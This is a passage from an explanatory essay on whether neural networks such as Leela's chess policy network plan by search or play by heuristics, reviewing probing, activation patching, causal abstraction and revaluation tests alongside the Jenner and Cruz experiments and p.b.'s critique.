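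On puzzles with such boards, the network chose Stockfish's top move 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on ordinary puzzles. It did far worse on artificial boards where White has up to four rooks and fifteen knights against a lone king. On those boards, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's top move and 13.8% were among Stockfish's top ten. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, the network was weaker than engines that search.

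If a network chooses moves using learned patterns, we would expect it to play legal moves but fail to pick good ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a board with fifteen knights may have dozens of winning moves outside Stockfish's top ten. A network that searches could also choose poorly on such boards if its value function had never learned to score them.

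## How the three views could be told apart

Poor play on a board with fifteen knights fits more than one of the three views. Telling them apart requires a case where they predict different results.

If either search view is right, representations of future states help cause the network's choice. If the heuristic view is right, the activations may still contain information about the future, but the choice doesn't depend on it. Search also requires the network to form at least two candidates and compare them; look-ahead alone does not require this. The two search views differ on whether the candidates are whole states or something coarser. Search should also carry over to new cases better than rules do.

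### What each view predicts

| Test | Search over compressed representations | Search over literal states | Heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Helps on hard problems, until errors in the code limit it | Helps on hard problems | Helps little |
| Longer solutions | Harder with each abstract step | Harder with each literal step | Depends on how familiar the pattern is |
| A changed goal | Adjusts at once if the code keeps what the new goal needs | Adjusts at once | Needs retraining |
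| Changed rules, given in the input | Adjusts if the change fits the code | Adjusts at once | Needs retraining |
| Unfamiliar layouts | Fails where the code merges situations that need different moves | Fails when solutions get too long | Fails as layouts look less like the training data |
| An edit to one intermediate state | Choice changes when the edit alters a future threat, group or partial plan | Choice changes when the edit alters a particular future state | No future state to edit |

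These are pure cases, and a real network may mix them, as Brinkmann and colleagues' path-finding network did.

Recurrent networks are the easiest to give extra computation, since they can run more passes before they move. Both search views predict that this helps on hard problems, because the network can examine more candidates or follow them further. A network that applies all its rules at once should gain little. However, rules can also correct one another over several passes, as seems to happen across the layers of Othello-GPT, and a recurrent network may just need a few passes to fill its memory. An improvement is better evidence for search if it appears mainly on problems with long solutions.

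Solution length can also separate the two search views. In the four-room building, the shortest route from the corner of A to D takes 12 steps and goes through two doors. If the rooms were nine cells wide instead of five, the route would take 22 steps but still go through two doors. A search over cells would have to go almost twice as deep, while a search over rooms would still need only two actions. The heuristics view doesn't directly predict either effect, since one rule can cover a pattern of any length. But long solutions are usually rare in training, so a network that uses rules would also find them hard. The test therefore works best on a network whose training data contained short and long solutions equally often.

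A search that takes the goal as an input should change course as soon as the goal changes. A compressed search also needs a code that keeps whatever the new goal depends on. For example, a search over rooms can switch its goal from room D to room C, but it can't aim for a particular cell in D. A rule learned for one goal should keep favouring that goal. But if training included many goals, the rules can use the goal as a feature ("if the target is to the left, go left"). All three views then predict success on familiar goals, so only tests on new goals can distinguish them.

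Changing the rules can help tell the three views apart only if the network's input shows the change. Leela's policy network encodes how knights move in its weights, so if knights moved like bishops, all three views would predict bad play until the network was retrained. A maze's walls are part of the input, so the views make different predictions when a new wall closes the usual route. A search over cells should find the detour. A search over rooms should also find it if the wall blocks a doorway, but might fail if the wall cuts a room in half, because the search represents the room as one place. Heuristics should keep sending the agent the usual way unless one of them happens to cover that kind of wall.

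All three kinds of network may get worse on unfamiliar layouts, so the pattern of errors is more useful for telling them apart than the number of errors. An agent that plans well in new buildings but keeps trying a locked door probably has a compressed representation that leaves out the key.

The edit is the only one of these tests that examines the network's internal states. Networks that use heuristics also have intermediate results, such as Othello-GPT's representation of the current board, and changing those can change the output. The search views predict, more specifically, that the edited state stands for a possible future and that the choice should change as if that future had become better or worse. If a chess network searches over threats, an edit to "the rook can mate on h4" should affect every line in which that threat matters. If it searches over whole boards, an edit to one future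 board should affect only the lines that pass through that board.

### Changing a reward or a transition

Psychologists have a similar problem telling whether a person's or animal's choices come from planning or habit. In a revaluation test, they teach the subject a task, change one part of it, and check whether the subject's choices elsewhere in the task adjust before the subject can relearn them.

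Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, used such tests to look for a method halfway between planning and habit. A planner calculates the value of each action from scratch, using a model of what leads to what. A creature of habit stores the values. The successor representation stores predictions about which states will follow. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the formula

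V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′), summed over all states s′

where M(s, s′) is how often the learner expects to visit s′ after starting in s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward there.

For example, suppose a hall has two doors. The left door leads to a red room and then to box X, which holds 10 coins. The right door leads to a blue room and then to box Y, which holds 1 coin. If we ignore the discount for later visits, M(left, X) is 1 and M(left, Y) is 0, so going left is worth 10. By the same calculation, going right is worth 1.

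The experimenter now starts the learner in the coloured rooms, never in the hall. In one version, the learner discovers that the contents of the boxes have been swapped. In the other, the boxes are unchanged, but the red room now leads to Y and the blue room to X. When the learner returns to the hall, going right is the better choice in both versions.

| Learner | Left and right after the coins swap | Left and right after the exits swap |
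|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 10 and 1, goes left | 10 and 1, goes left |
| Successor representation | 1 and 10, goes right | 10 and 1, goes left |
| Planning with a model | 1 and 10, goes right | 1 and 10, goes right |

The learner with stored values fails both times because it has had no new experience in the hall. The successor representation adapts to the new coins, since it only has to multiply its old predictions by the new rewards. It fails when the exits swap, because its prediction for the left door still ends at X.

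The people in Momennejad and colleagues' experiments adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, as the successor representation predicts. But a planner that learns about rewards faster than about transitions could show the same pattern. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulated such a planner, with learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. After one surprise, it corrects 90% of its error about a reward but only 30% of its error about a transition, so it could be slow to react to a changed transition, such as swapped exits.

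A neural network doesn't need search to adjust to a new reward. It could store predictions about the future and combine them with the new reward in a single step. Changing a transition is a harder test than changing the reward.

### When a planner fails the test

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) improves an earlier revaluation test for artificial agents called LoCA (Local Change Adaptation). The environment has two end points, T1 and T2. In the first phase, the agent trains everywhere and gets a reward of 4 for reaching T1 and 2 for reaching T2. In the second, the reward for reaching T1 drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave. The researchers then stop the agent from learning and test it from starting points all over the environment.

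Suppose an agent outside the zone is five steps from T1 and eight from T2, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95. At first, T1 is worth 4 × 0.95⁵, or about 3.1, and T2 is worth 2 × 0.95⁸, or about 1.3. After the change, T1 is worth about 0.8, so the agent should turn round, although it has learned nothing new about its current position.

Wan and colleagues first tested three simple agents that each learned a model and planned with it. All three did equally well in the first phase, but only one adapted in the second. One that failed updated values only for the state it was in, so what it learned about T1 never spread beyond the zone. The other used a model that predicted two steps ahead under the agent's old policy. A model-free agent scored higher than both of these because it kept walking to T1 and collecting a reward of 1, while they mostly wandered back and forth and got nothing.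 A higher score after the change is therefore not enough to show planning.

PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn neural network models of their environments, also failed. Their models kept overestimating the reward at T1 if the agents retained their old experience, but if the researchers cleared it, the models learned the new reward and forgot the rewards everywhere else. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) addresses this by discarding old experience only near the change. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) makes the test harder by adding random rewards and changes to the transitions.

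MuZero failed the earlier version of LoCA despite its built-in search. Failing a revaluation test is weak evidence against search, because the agent may fail due to how it learns about the change. Researchers can avoid this problem in a fixed-weight network by putting the change into the input, for instance by moving a target or adding a wall.

### What a probe can prove

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of how a probe can mislead. A network adds three numbers, x, y and z. Its middle layer has three neurons, which compute x + y, x + y + z, and z. The output copies the second neuron and ignores the other two. A probe on the first neuron still recovers x + y perfectly, which might wrongly suggest that the network adds x and y first and then adds z.

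A probe may also compute the property it is meant to detect. A chess position largely determines the best move two turns ahead, so a powerful probe could compute that move from the network's encoding of the current board, even if the network never did.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They then gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict those labels. ELMo wasn't trained on the random labels, so only the probe can learn them. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

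A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was only 4.5 points. A linear probe, which takes weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. Shrinking the larger probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely affected its accuracy on the real labels.

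Control tasks have become a common baseline, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents them as one, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the way Hewitt and Liang built theirs. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but it gets one fixed label in the control task, so the control rewards pure memorisation and hardly resembles the real task. For plans, it is probably more useful to train the same probe on the raw board and on a network with random weights. If either version does nearly as well as the original probe, the original is probably working out the plan itself rather than reading it from the network.

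Even with these controls, a probe can pick up something else that correlates with its target. *Searching for Search* mentions probes that predict "king safety" from AlphaZero's activations. These probes might be responding to the number of pieces left on the board, which is related to king safety.

### Edits that work by another route

Changing a network's activations shows whether the output depends on them, but the edit may work through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions often push activations away from those the network normally produces. Some experiments multiply a feature by as much as 15.

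Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) tested whether researchers could detect edits that produce the right output through the wrong mechanism. They planted extra pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on the ordinary test prompts, but some edits activated them. In one task, the model continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", and the edit should switch the pronoun. Liu and Chen could turn off the planted pathways to find out which successful edits had relied on them.

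Measuring how far the edited activations were from normal ones didn't reveal which successes came from planted pathways. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at picking out these successes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The edited activations in these cases were, if anything, closer to normal than those in the genuine successes.

Liu and Chen's check keeps each neuron in later layers within the range it has in normal runs that give the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

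Edits optimised by an algorithm to produce the desired answer were especially prone to this problem. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways visibly affected individual neurons, they accounted for most of the decision in 81% to 100% of the successful optimised edits. The problem was much rarer without planted pathways. In ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on out-of-range neurons, although the share was about 30% for one type of optimised edit in Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task. The check can't rule out cases where only the combination of neuron values is unusual.

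An edit can also change a network's output through normal parts of the network that bypass any planning. For example, strengthening a language model's representation of a later word might only make that word more likely, without affecting the words before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) checks for this by freezing the model's other features during the edit, and *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a representation as a plan only if it influences the words leading up to the planned one.

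Failed edits are also ambiguous, because later layers may undo their effects or several components may support the same answer, as the rules in the arithmetic models did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore looks for a combination of results: copying the activations restores the behaviour, removing them destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and these results hold on new examples.

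### Testing a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction is a stricter test because the results of many edits must all match one proposed algorithm. In Geiger and colleagues' method, a researcher writes down the algorithm, matches its variables to places in the network, and swaps activations between runs. The network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's would if the matching variables were swapped.

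Their example uses the same addition task. The proposed algorithm first computes S = x + y and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3) the answer is 6. If we replace S with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6), the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. A network that works this way should also give 12 when we make the same swap in the part that holds S. In the misleading network, swapping the first neuron leaves the answer at 6 and swapping the second makes it 15, so the network uses neither neuron as S. The algorithm suggested by the probe is therefore wrong, even though the probe result was correct.

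A variable may also be spread over many neurons, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses a method that learns which combinations of neurons to swap. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that activation patching, ablation and steering fit into the same framework. They measure success by the share of swaps after which the network does what the algorithm predicts.

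The same kind of swap can test whether a network compares alternatives. Suppose we add a door between C and D in the four-room building, so that an agent in A can reach D through either B or C. Suppose also that obstacles make the routes longer in some runs than in others.

| Run | Steps through B | Steps through C | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layout | 12 | 16 | B |
| Second layout | 20 | 24 | B |
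| First layout, with the estimate for B copied from the second | 20 | 16 | C |

The agent heads for B in both ordinary runs. If the network estimates the lengths of both routes and picks the shorter one, the swap should send the agent to C. If the copied activations contain only a decision to go to B, the agent should still go to B.

This test doesn't show where the estimates come from. The network could be estimating the length of a route with a rule, such as counting obstacles. To help find out, researchers could also edit the part of the network that represents the door from B to D, so that the door appears locked. If the network works through the route, this should change the estimate for B but not the one for C.

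To identify the units, researchers also need swaps that should make no difference. If the network treats all of room B as one state, exchanging its representations of two futures that enter B at different cells should change nothing later in the computation. If it searches over cells, the exchange should change the next predicted steps.

### Candidates in an unexpected format

In all these tests, the researcher chooses what to look for. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that causal abstraction can test an algorithm or a matching of variables only after someone has supplied it. This is a particular problem for compressed search. *Searching for Search* warns that people may set out to test whether a network proposes candidates but end up testing whether it proposes them in a format their method can detect, in which case a negative result rules out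 only that format.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a network searches and, if it does, a 30% chance that it searches over whole future boards, which a linear probe would be certain to find. If the probe finds none, the probability of search over whole boards falls from 15% to zero, but the probability of any search falls only from 50% to about 41% (0.35/0.85).

More flexible methods have the opposite problem. Instead of missing a compressed code, they can find one that isn't there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping between network and algorithm can be any function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights passed 100% of the swaps for an algorithm that completes sentences with the right person's name, even though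 such models can't do this task. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) recommends fixing a set of simple mappings in advance and using interventions to check the results.

Researchers can make negative results more informative by trying their method on a network that is known to search over learned states, such as MuZero. If the method can't find the candidates in MuZero's hidden states, its failure to find them in another network is little evidence that they aren't there.

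It also helps to start with what the network's own parts do, rather than with a list of concepts. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* found a Sokoban agent's plan this way, and its edits changed the agent's moves more reliably than earlier edits based on probes. *Searching for Search* similarly favours tools that measure many things at once when nobody yet knows the right question to ask. Behaviour also gives hints, because a network that makes the same mistake in two situations may represent them as the same.

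### A protocol for a new network

A study of a new network could run the tests in this order:

1. **Choose the problems.** Use a task on which simple rules fail and in which solutions vary in length. Set some layouts aside and freeze the network's weights.
2. **Test behaviour.** Allow extra passes if the network has a loop. Lengthen solutions in literal steps and in abstract steps separately, then change the goal and the rules through the input. If none of this produces the responses that search predicts, heuristics become more likely.
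3. **Write down the rival algorithms.** Include one that uses only heuristics. For each search algorithm, name the candidates, their units and the format in which the network might store them.
4. **Probe for the candidates.** Use simple probes and compare them with probes on the raw input and on an untrained network. The checklist for agents in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) also asks for predictions several steps ahead, since a probe for the next action may find only the decision.
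5. **Check the method.** Try it on a network that searches by design and on one with random weights. It should find candidates in the first and none in the second.
6. **Edit the candidates.** Swap activations between ordinary runs, swap unrelated activations as a control, and check that later layers behave normally. If the choice doesn't respond, the probes may have found information that the network doesn't use.
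7. **Edit the alternatives.** Make a rejected option look better, or the chosen one look worse, and see whether the choice switches as the algorithm predicts. If only edits to the chosen line matter, the evidence supports look-ahead but not search.
8. **Test the units.** Swap futures that a compressed code would merge and a literal search would keep apart.
9. **Repeat the edits on the layouts set aside in step 1.** Report every format tried, including those that failed. If the network behaved like a searcher in step 2 but no candidates turned up, go back to step 3 with different units before concluding that it uses heuristics.

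## Whether a chess network's choice depends on future moves

Jenner and colleagues carried out several steps of this protocol on Leela's policy network, which plays strong chess. They selected positions on which simple rules tend to fail, looked inside the network for information about a later move, and edited that information to see whether the immediate choice changed. They ran the network without the engine's usual tree search, so it had one forward pass per position.

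### How the network takes in a board

The network has about 109 million parameters, roughly as many as the smallest GPT-2. It receives the board as 64 lists of numbers, one per square. Each list uses 12 yes-or-no values to show which piece, if any, is on the square (six kinds for each side), and includes a few facts about the whole position, such as castling rights. Another 64 yes-or-no values mark the squares that some kind of piece could reach from this one in a single move. The input therefore contains part of the geometry of chess, so the network doesn't have to learn that some kind of piece can move from d4 to h4 in one move.

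An attention head computes one number for each ordered pair of squares, which sets how much information one square receives from the other. Each head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 of these links, and the network's 360 heads have about 1.5 million in total. A module called smolgen, which ordinary transformers lack, adjusts the links. According to Miłosz and colleagues, smolgen bases these adjustments on a compressed representation of the whole board in a newer Leela network. Jenner and colleagues measured the links after adjustment and didn't study smolgen's contribution.

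After the last layer, the network computes two vectors for every square, one for the square as a starting point and one for it as a landing place. A move from a to b gets the score

score(a → b) = start_a · land_b

and the network then discards illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers use the same layout, so that information about a future move sits on the squares where that move starts or lands. All their tests depend on this guess. It has some later support, since Lin and colleagues found that the information behind a move converges on its two squares over the layers of a newer Leela network.

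The original network receives earlier positions from the game as well as the current board. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to use only the current board, so that they would not have to invent a plausible history for every altered position. The fine-tuned version plays as well as the original.

### Choosing the puzzles and altering them

They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each has a single winning move and comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. If we count each side's moves separately, the principal variation on g6 has three moves: knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4. A puzzle stayed in the dataset if it met three conditions:

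- Leela gave at least 50% probability to every move the player had to find.
- A much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave none of those moves more than 10%.
- The weaker network gave the opponent's first reply at least 50%, so there was one clear line to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles passed the selection, or 2.5% of the original set. Most of them involve sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original set.

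Activation patching also needs an altered copy of each position. For every puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. It kept a candidate only if Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the weaker network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. It also discarded changes that greatly improved the player's position, since leaving the enemy queen open to capture, for example, makes any other move look worse. From the remaining candidates, it picked the one that changed the weaker network's output least. The selected change therefore has a large effect on Leela's output and little effect on the weaker network's.

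In the running puzzle, the alteration is at h6. Black's king is on h8, and White's queen stops it from escaping to g8. When the black pawn on h7 captures the knight, it opens the file between the king and h4, so the rook can give mate from h4. A pawn on h6 would block the file, and White would have given up the knight for nothing.

### What happens at h4

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time. In the g6 puzzle, the square with the largest effect depends on the layer. In an early layer it is h6, the only square where the two inputs differ, and in a late layer it is g6, the square the output uses to score the knight move. Both results follow from the architecture. In the middle layers, the largest effect is at h4, where the rook will land two moves later. The two boards are identical at h4, so any difference in its activations must have come from other squares.

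The same pattern holds on average over the whole dataset. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. As a demanding control, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. These effects averaged 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

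The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it differs from the square of the first move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation. They also point out that hiding an opponent's best reply wouldn't make the first move look worse. In the g6 puzzle, removing information about the pawn capture shouldn't make the network less likely to choose the knight move. They couldn't explain why the squares where moves start matter less than the squares where they land.

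### How the information gets back to g6

To find out what carries the information from h4 to g6, the researchers patched the output of each attention head in turn. The twelfth head in layer 12, L12H12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the strongest of its 4,096 links ran from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first.

They then set that single link, one of 1.5 million, to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, a much larger effect than setting the head's 4,095 other links to zero all at once. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so either the information has other routes or the choice doesn't depend on it as much. In puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, nearly all the effects were weaker, and L12H12's other links together mattered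 more than this one, so the head may have a different function there.

Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", meaning from later moves in the game to earlier ones. Inside the network, the information goes from one square to another within a single pass.

They also looked for parts of the network that work out the effects of a future move. They inspected attention patterns and found 22 heads whose links follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could pass on what the rook would attack from its new square. To test this, they cut every link leading out of the third move's landing square in the heads for that kind of piece, except the link to the square the piece comes from. In the g6 puzzle, that would mean cutting the rook heads' links out of h4 but keeping the one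 to d4, the rook's starting square. The network could still represent the rook's move to h4, but it should no longer detect the rook's attack on the king from there.

The experiment used only puzzles with more than three moves, so that the third move still had consequences to work out. In 60% of them, the cut lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5. Cutting the same square's links in heads for other kinds of piece had little effect, as did cutting links from a random square. The effect therefore depends on which piece will later stand on the square. This is the closest the experiments come to finding part of a transition model. But the network also uses these heads to process the current position, and a rule about rooks that can reach the king's file would need some of the same links.

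### Reading the third move off the activations

The probe copies the way an attention head matches squares. Given the landing square of the first move, it scores every square y as a possible landing square for the third:

score(y) = (U · h_y) · (V · h_g6) + c

Here h_y is the list of activations at y, and h_g6 is the list at g6 (in other puzzles, wherever the first move lands). U and V are learned matrices that each reduce 768 numbers to 32, and c is a learned constant. On the running puzzle, the probe succeeds if the square h4 gets the highest score. A second probe of the same form predicts where the third move starts, given where it lands.

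Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy in predicting the third move's landing square rose through most of the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Training the network therefore made the third move much easier to read, and the 92% can't be due to the probe alone. That figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear line, because in other positions nobody knows which future move to look for.

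In an interview with Daniel Filan, published as *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that a probe result alone would not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. He put more weight on the interventions, which change the network's choice but are less obviously about future moves. Together, the probes and interventions do not quite show that the network uses information about future moves to choose its move. Subtracting the direction that the probe reads often damages the network's play, but random changes to the activations can do as much damage. The team also had no result in which writing a different future move into the activations made the network switch to a matching first move.

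Jenner told Filan that the effects tend to be large where they appear but are absent in some puzzles, even among those selected for the experiments. In a comment on the post announcing the paper, Jenner adds that, anecdotally, the mechanisms are much less common in random positions. So the experiments show that future moves can drive the network's choice in sharp tactical positions, but not how often this happens over a whole game.

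### Five and seven moves ahead

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used the same tools to study later moves in the same fine-tuned network. Cruz reused Jenner and colleagues' puzzles for five-move lines and assembled about 2,200 more puzzles with seven-move lines, in which the seventh move is the player's fourth.

Cruz labelled each puzzle by the squares on which its moves land, giving a new digit to each new square. The g6 puzzle is 112: the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands on h4. This turned out to be a useful way of sorting puzzles, because the results vary a great deal between the groups. For the fifth move, the size of the patching effect depends on how that move relates to the two before it:

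| Group | What happens on moves three to five | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The player captures the piece the opponent just moved | Weak |

The third move shows the same ordering in three-move puzzles. The seventh move also shows it, but less reliably. The head L12H12 fits the pattern too, and in some groups it links the fifth move's square directly to the first move's. Cruz infers that the network uses similar mechanisms for the third, fifth and seventh moves, as a general method would, instead of learning separate rules for each distance. One exception is the group 12334, where L12H12 should mainly carry information from the fifth move but carries it from the third.

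In seven-move puzzles where almost every move lands on a new square, the probe's accuracy falls with each of the player's later moves. For the seventh move, it is only slightly more accurate than a probe on a network with random weights, and patching that move's square has a small effect. Seven moves ahead is therefore close to the limit of what these methods can detect, and most of the evidence concerns the third and fifth moves.

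The probes also recovered the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching the squares of those moves had no strong direct effect in any group. The network may use this information indirectly, or its choice may not depend on what the probes detect.

Different heads matter in different kinds of position. L12H12 has its largest effect in puzzles that end in checkmate. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, carries information back mainly in longer puzzles that don't end in checkmate. In three-move puzzles where the opponent's reply lands away from the first move's square, no single head has an especially large effect. If the network has a general look-ahead procedure, it is spread over parts that specialise in particular tactical patterns. The network therefore looks somewhat more like a large set of rules about sequences of moves, and less like Shannon's program, which treats every position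 alike.

### Two lines in one position

Every puzzle so far had one best line, and following one line is look-ahead rather than search. As Jenner points out in the same post, a network could examine a single promising line and play a safe move instead if that line fails. Cruz therefore looked for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each of these moves had to lead to a clear reply and a clear third move. The player's four landing squares had to be different, and neither line could end in mate. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

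Cruz made altered copies in which the first moves of both lines, A and B, were worse, then patched one square at a time. Patching the square where B's *third* move lands often raised the odds of A's *first* move, and vice versa. L12H12 linked each line's later square to that line's own first move, with little crossing between the lines. This is evidence that the network holds information about two futures in the same forward pass and that both affect its choice, rather than that it only ever follows one line. The groups are small, however, with between 36 and 111 puzzles in the main results.

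A rise in one move's probability when patching lowers another's score is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines, because the output stage produces this automatically. Leela's probabilities have to add up to 100%. Suppose A and B each have 45% and all other moves share 10%. If patching lowers B's score by 1 and leaves every other score alone, B falls to 23% and A rises to 63%. Any policy network compares its moves in this way, even one made entirely of heuristics. To count as search, the network would have to generate B's continuation, evaluate it, and use that evaluation to score B's first move. Cruz's results fit that description, but they also fit two learned patterns that each depend on a later square. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

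Jenner described a more informative test to Filan. In a few hand-made positions, two different first moves each started a winning attack. Disrupting one of these moves inside the network left its estimate of winning high, but disrupting both lowered it. The estimate isn't divided among moves, so this result can't be explained by move probabilities having to add up to one. It would be expected if the network used the value of the better line, as minimax does for the player to move. But a rule such as "winning if either pattern is present" would give the same result, and the team never turned the test into a systematic experiment.

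### Squares, moves and boards

These experiments found representations of squares and moves in the activations, partly because of where the researchers looked. Leela's input has one position for each square, its output scores moves by their squares, and the researchers patched squares and trained probes to identify squares. A threat such as "mate on the h-file" might be spread over h4, h6 and h8, and patching one square at a time would detect only part of it. The puzzles in which no single head stands out could involve such distributed representations, or they could involve little look-ahead.

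The results also don't show that the network represents whole future boards. Jenner and colleagues first considered probing for future board states, but it was unclear how to label them. The network might represent only the most likely future board, several possible ones, or a separate board for each candidate move, and each would need a different probe. They probed for single moves instead, so whole boards remain largely untested in this network.

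A move is also a much shorter description of the future than a full position, since naming two squares takes 12 bits and specifying a legal position takes about 148. Yet the current board and a list of moves together determine the later board completely. The information at h4 could therefore be part of a compact, lossless code for a future board, or it could be all that the network represents about that future. To distinguish these possibilities, an experiment would need two lines of play that reach h4 with the same piece but leave different boards. It would then test whether the network still represents the boards differently when the difference doesn't affect the choice of move.

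## How much of the chess network's play look-ahead explains

A rival reading of the evidence from Jenner and colleagues is that the network might depend on information about h4 without working out any line of play. The main proponent of this reading is p.b., a pseudonymous chess player on LessWrong, an online forum where AI researchers discuss their work.

### Patterns several moves long

p.b. illustrates this reading with the sacrifice on g6 in *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, an exchange with Jenner. A network could learn that the knight move is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. At first this rule would favour some sacrifices that fail. With more examples, the network would learn exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the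 check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

The result is what p.b. calls a multi-move pattern, which is still a heuristic no matter how many moves it spans. The pattern depends on whether the rook can use h4, so patching h4 would disrupt it just as it would disrupt look-ahead.

A network that relies on patterns and one that looks ahead should differ on unfamiliar positions. Suppose no training game had shown a piece blocking this mate. The network that relies on patterns would play the sacrifice even with a black bishop on d2, although it might represent bishop moves for other purposes. The network that looks ahead would consider the rook check, find the bishop's reply, and reject the sacrifice.

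Jenner doubts there is a clear boundary between a learned pattern and an algorithm. A network that has learned about the bishop's block on h6 might apply it only to a rook on h4, to any rook check on the h-file, to every rook mate, or to bishop mates as well. Each step makes the pattern more general, until it is hard to distinguish from an algorithm. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because one attention head seems to carry information about future moves in a wide range of positions.

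According to p.b., look-ahead is a different ability from pattern recognition, however broad the pattern. A strong player recognises the g6 sacrifice at a glance, but has to work through an unfamiliar combination one move at a time. To test which ability a network uses, p.b. proposed training one to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced mate, with one tactical theme left out of the mate-prediction data but kept in the move data. A network that looks ahead could follow its own moves to the mate, but one that relies on patterns would never have seen that theme labelled as mate. Jenner expected mate prediction to generalise to a narrow theme anyway if the two predictions share most of their computation, so the test might not distinguish look-ahead from pattern recognition.

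### A test on composed problems

The test that p.b. did run uses Leela's second output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. If Leela picks the first move of a mating line because it has calculated the mate, this output should show a high chance of winning. The estimated chance of winning could stay low if Leela picks the move because of a pattern.

The positions came from chess problems on the website of Schwalbe, a German association for chess composition. Composers design these problems to be hard to guess, and the positions look unlike those in ordinary games. Of the 193,704 problems, 54,424 remained after p.b. removed those with invented rules and checked the rest with Stockfish. In many of these, White is winning easily and the challenge is to find the *fastest* mate, which Leela was never trained to do. Keeping only problems with a single winning move left 1,895,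 of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the mates. It did better on deeper mates than on shallow ones, although deeper mates are usually harder for people and for search programs. The estimated chance of winning was around 40% on the mates whose first move Leela found, whatever their length, and around 30% on those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to almost zero even if Leela had chosen the winning move.

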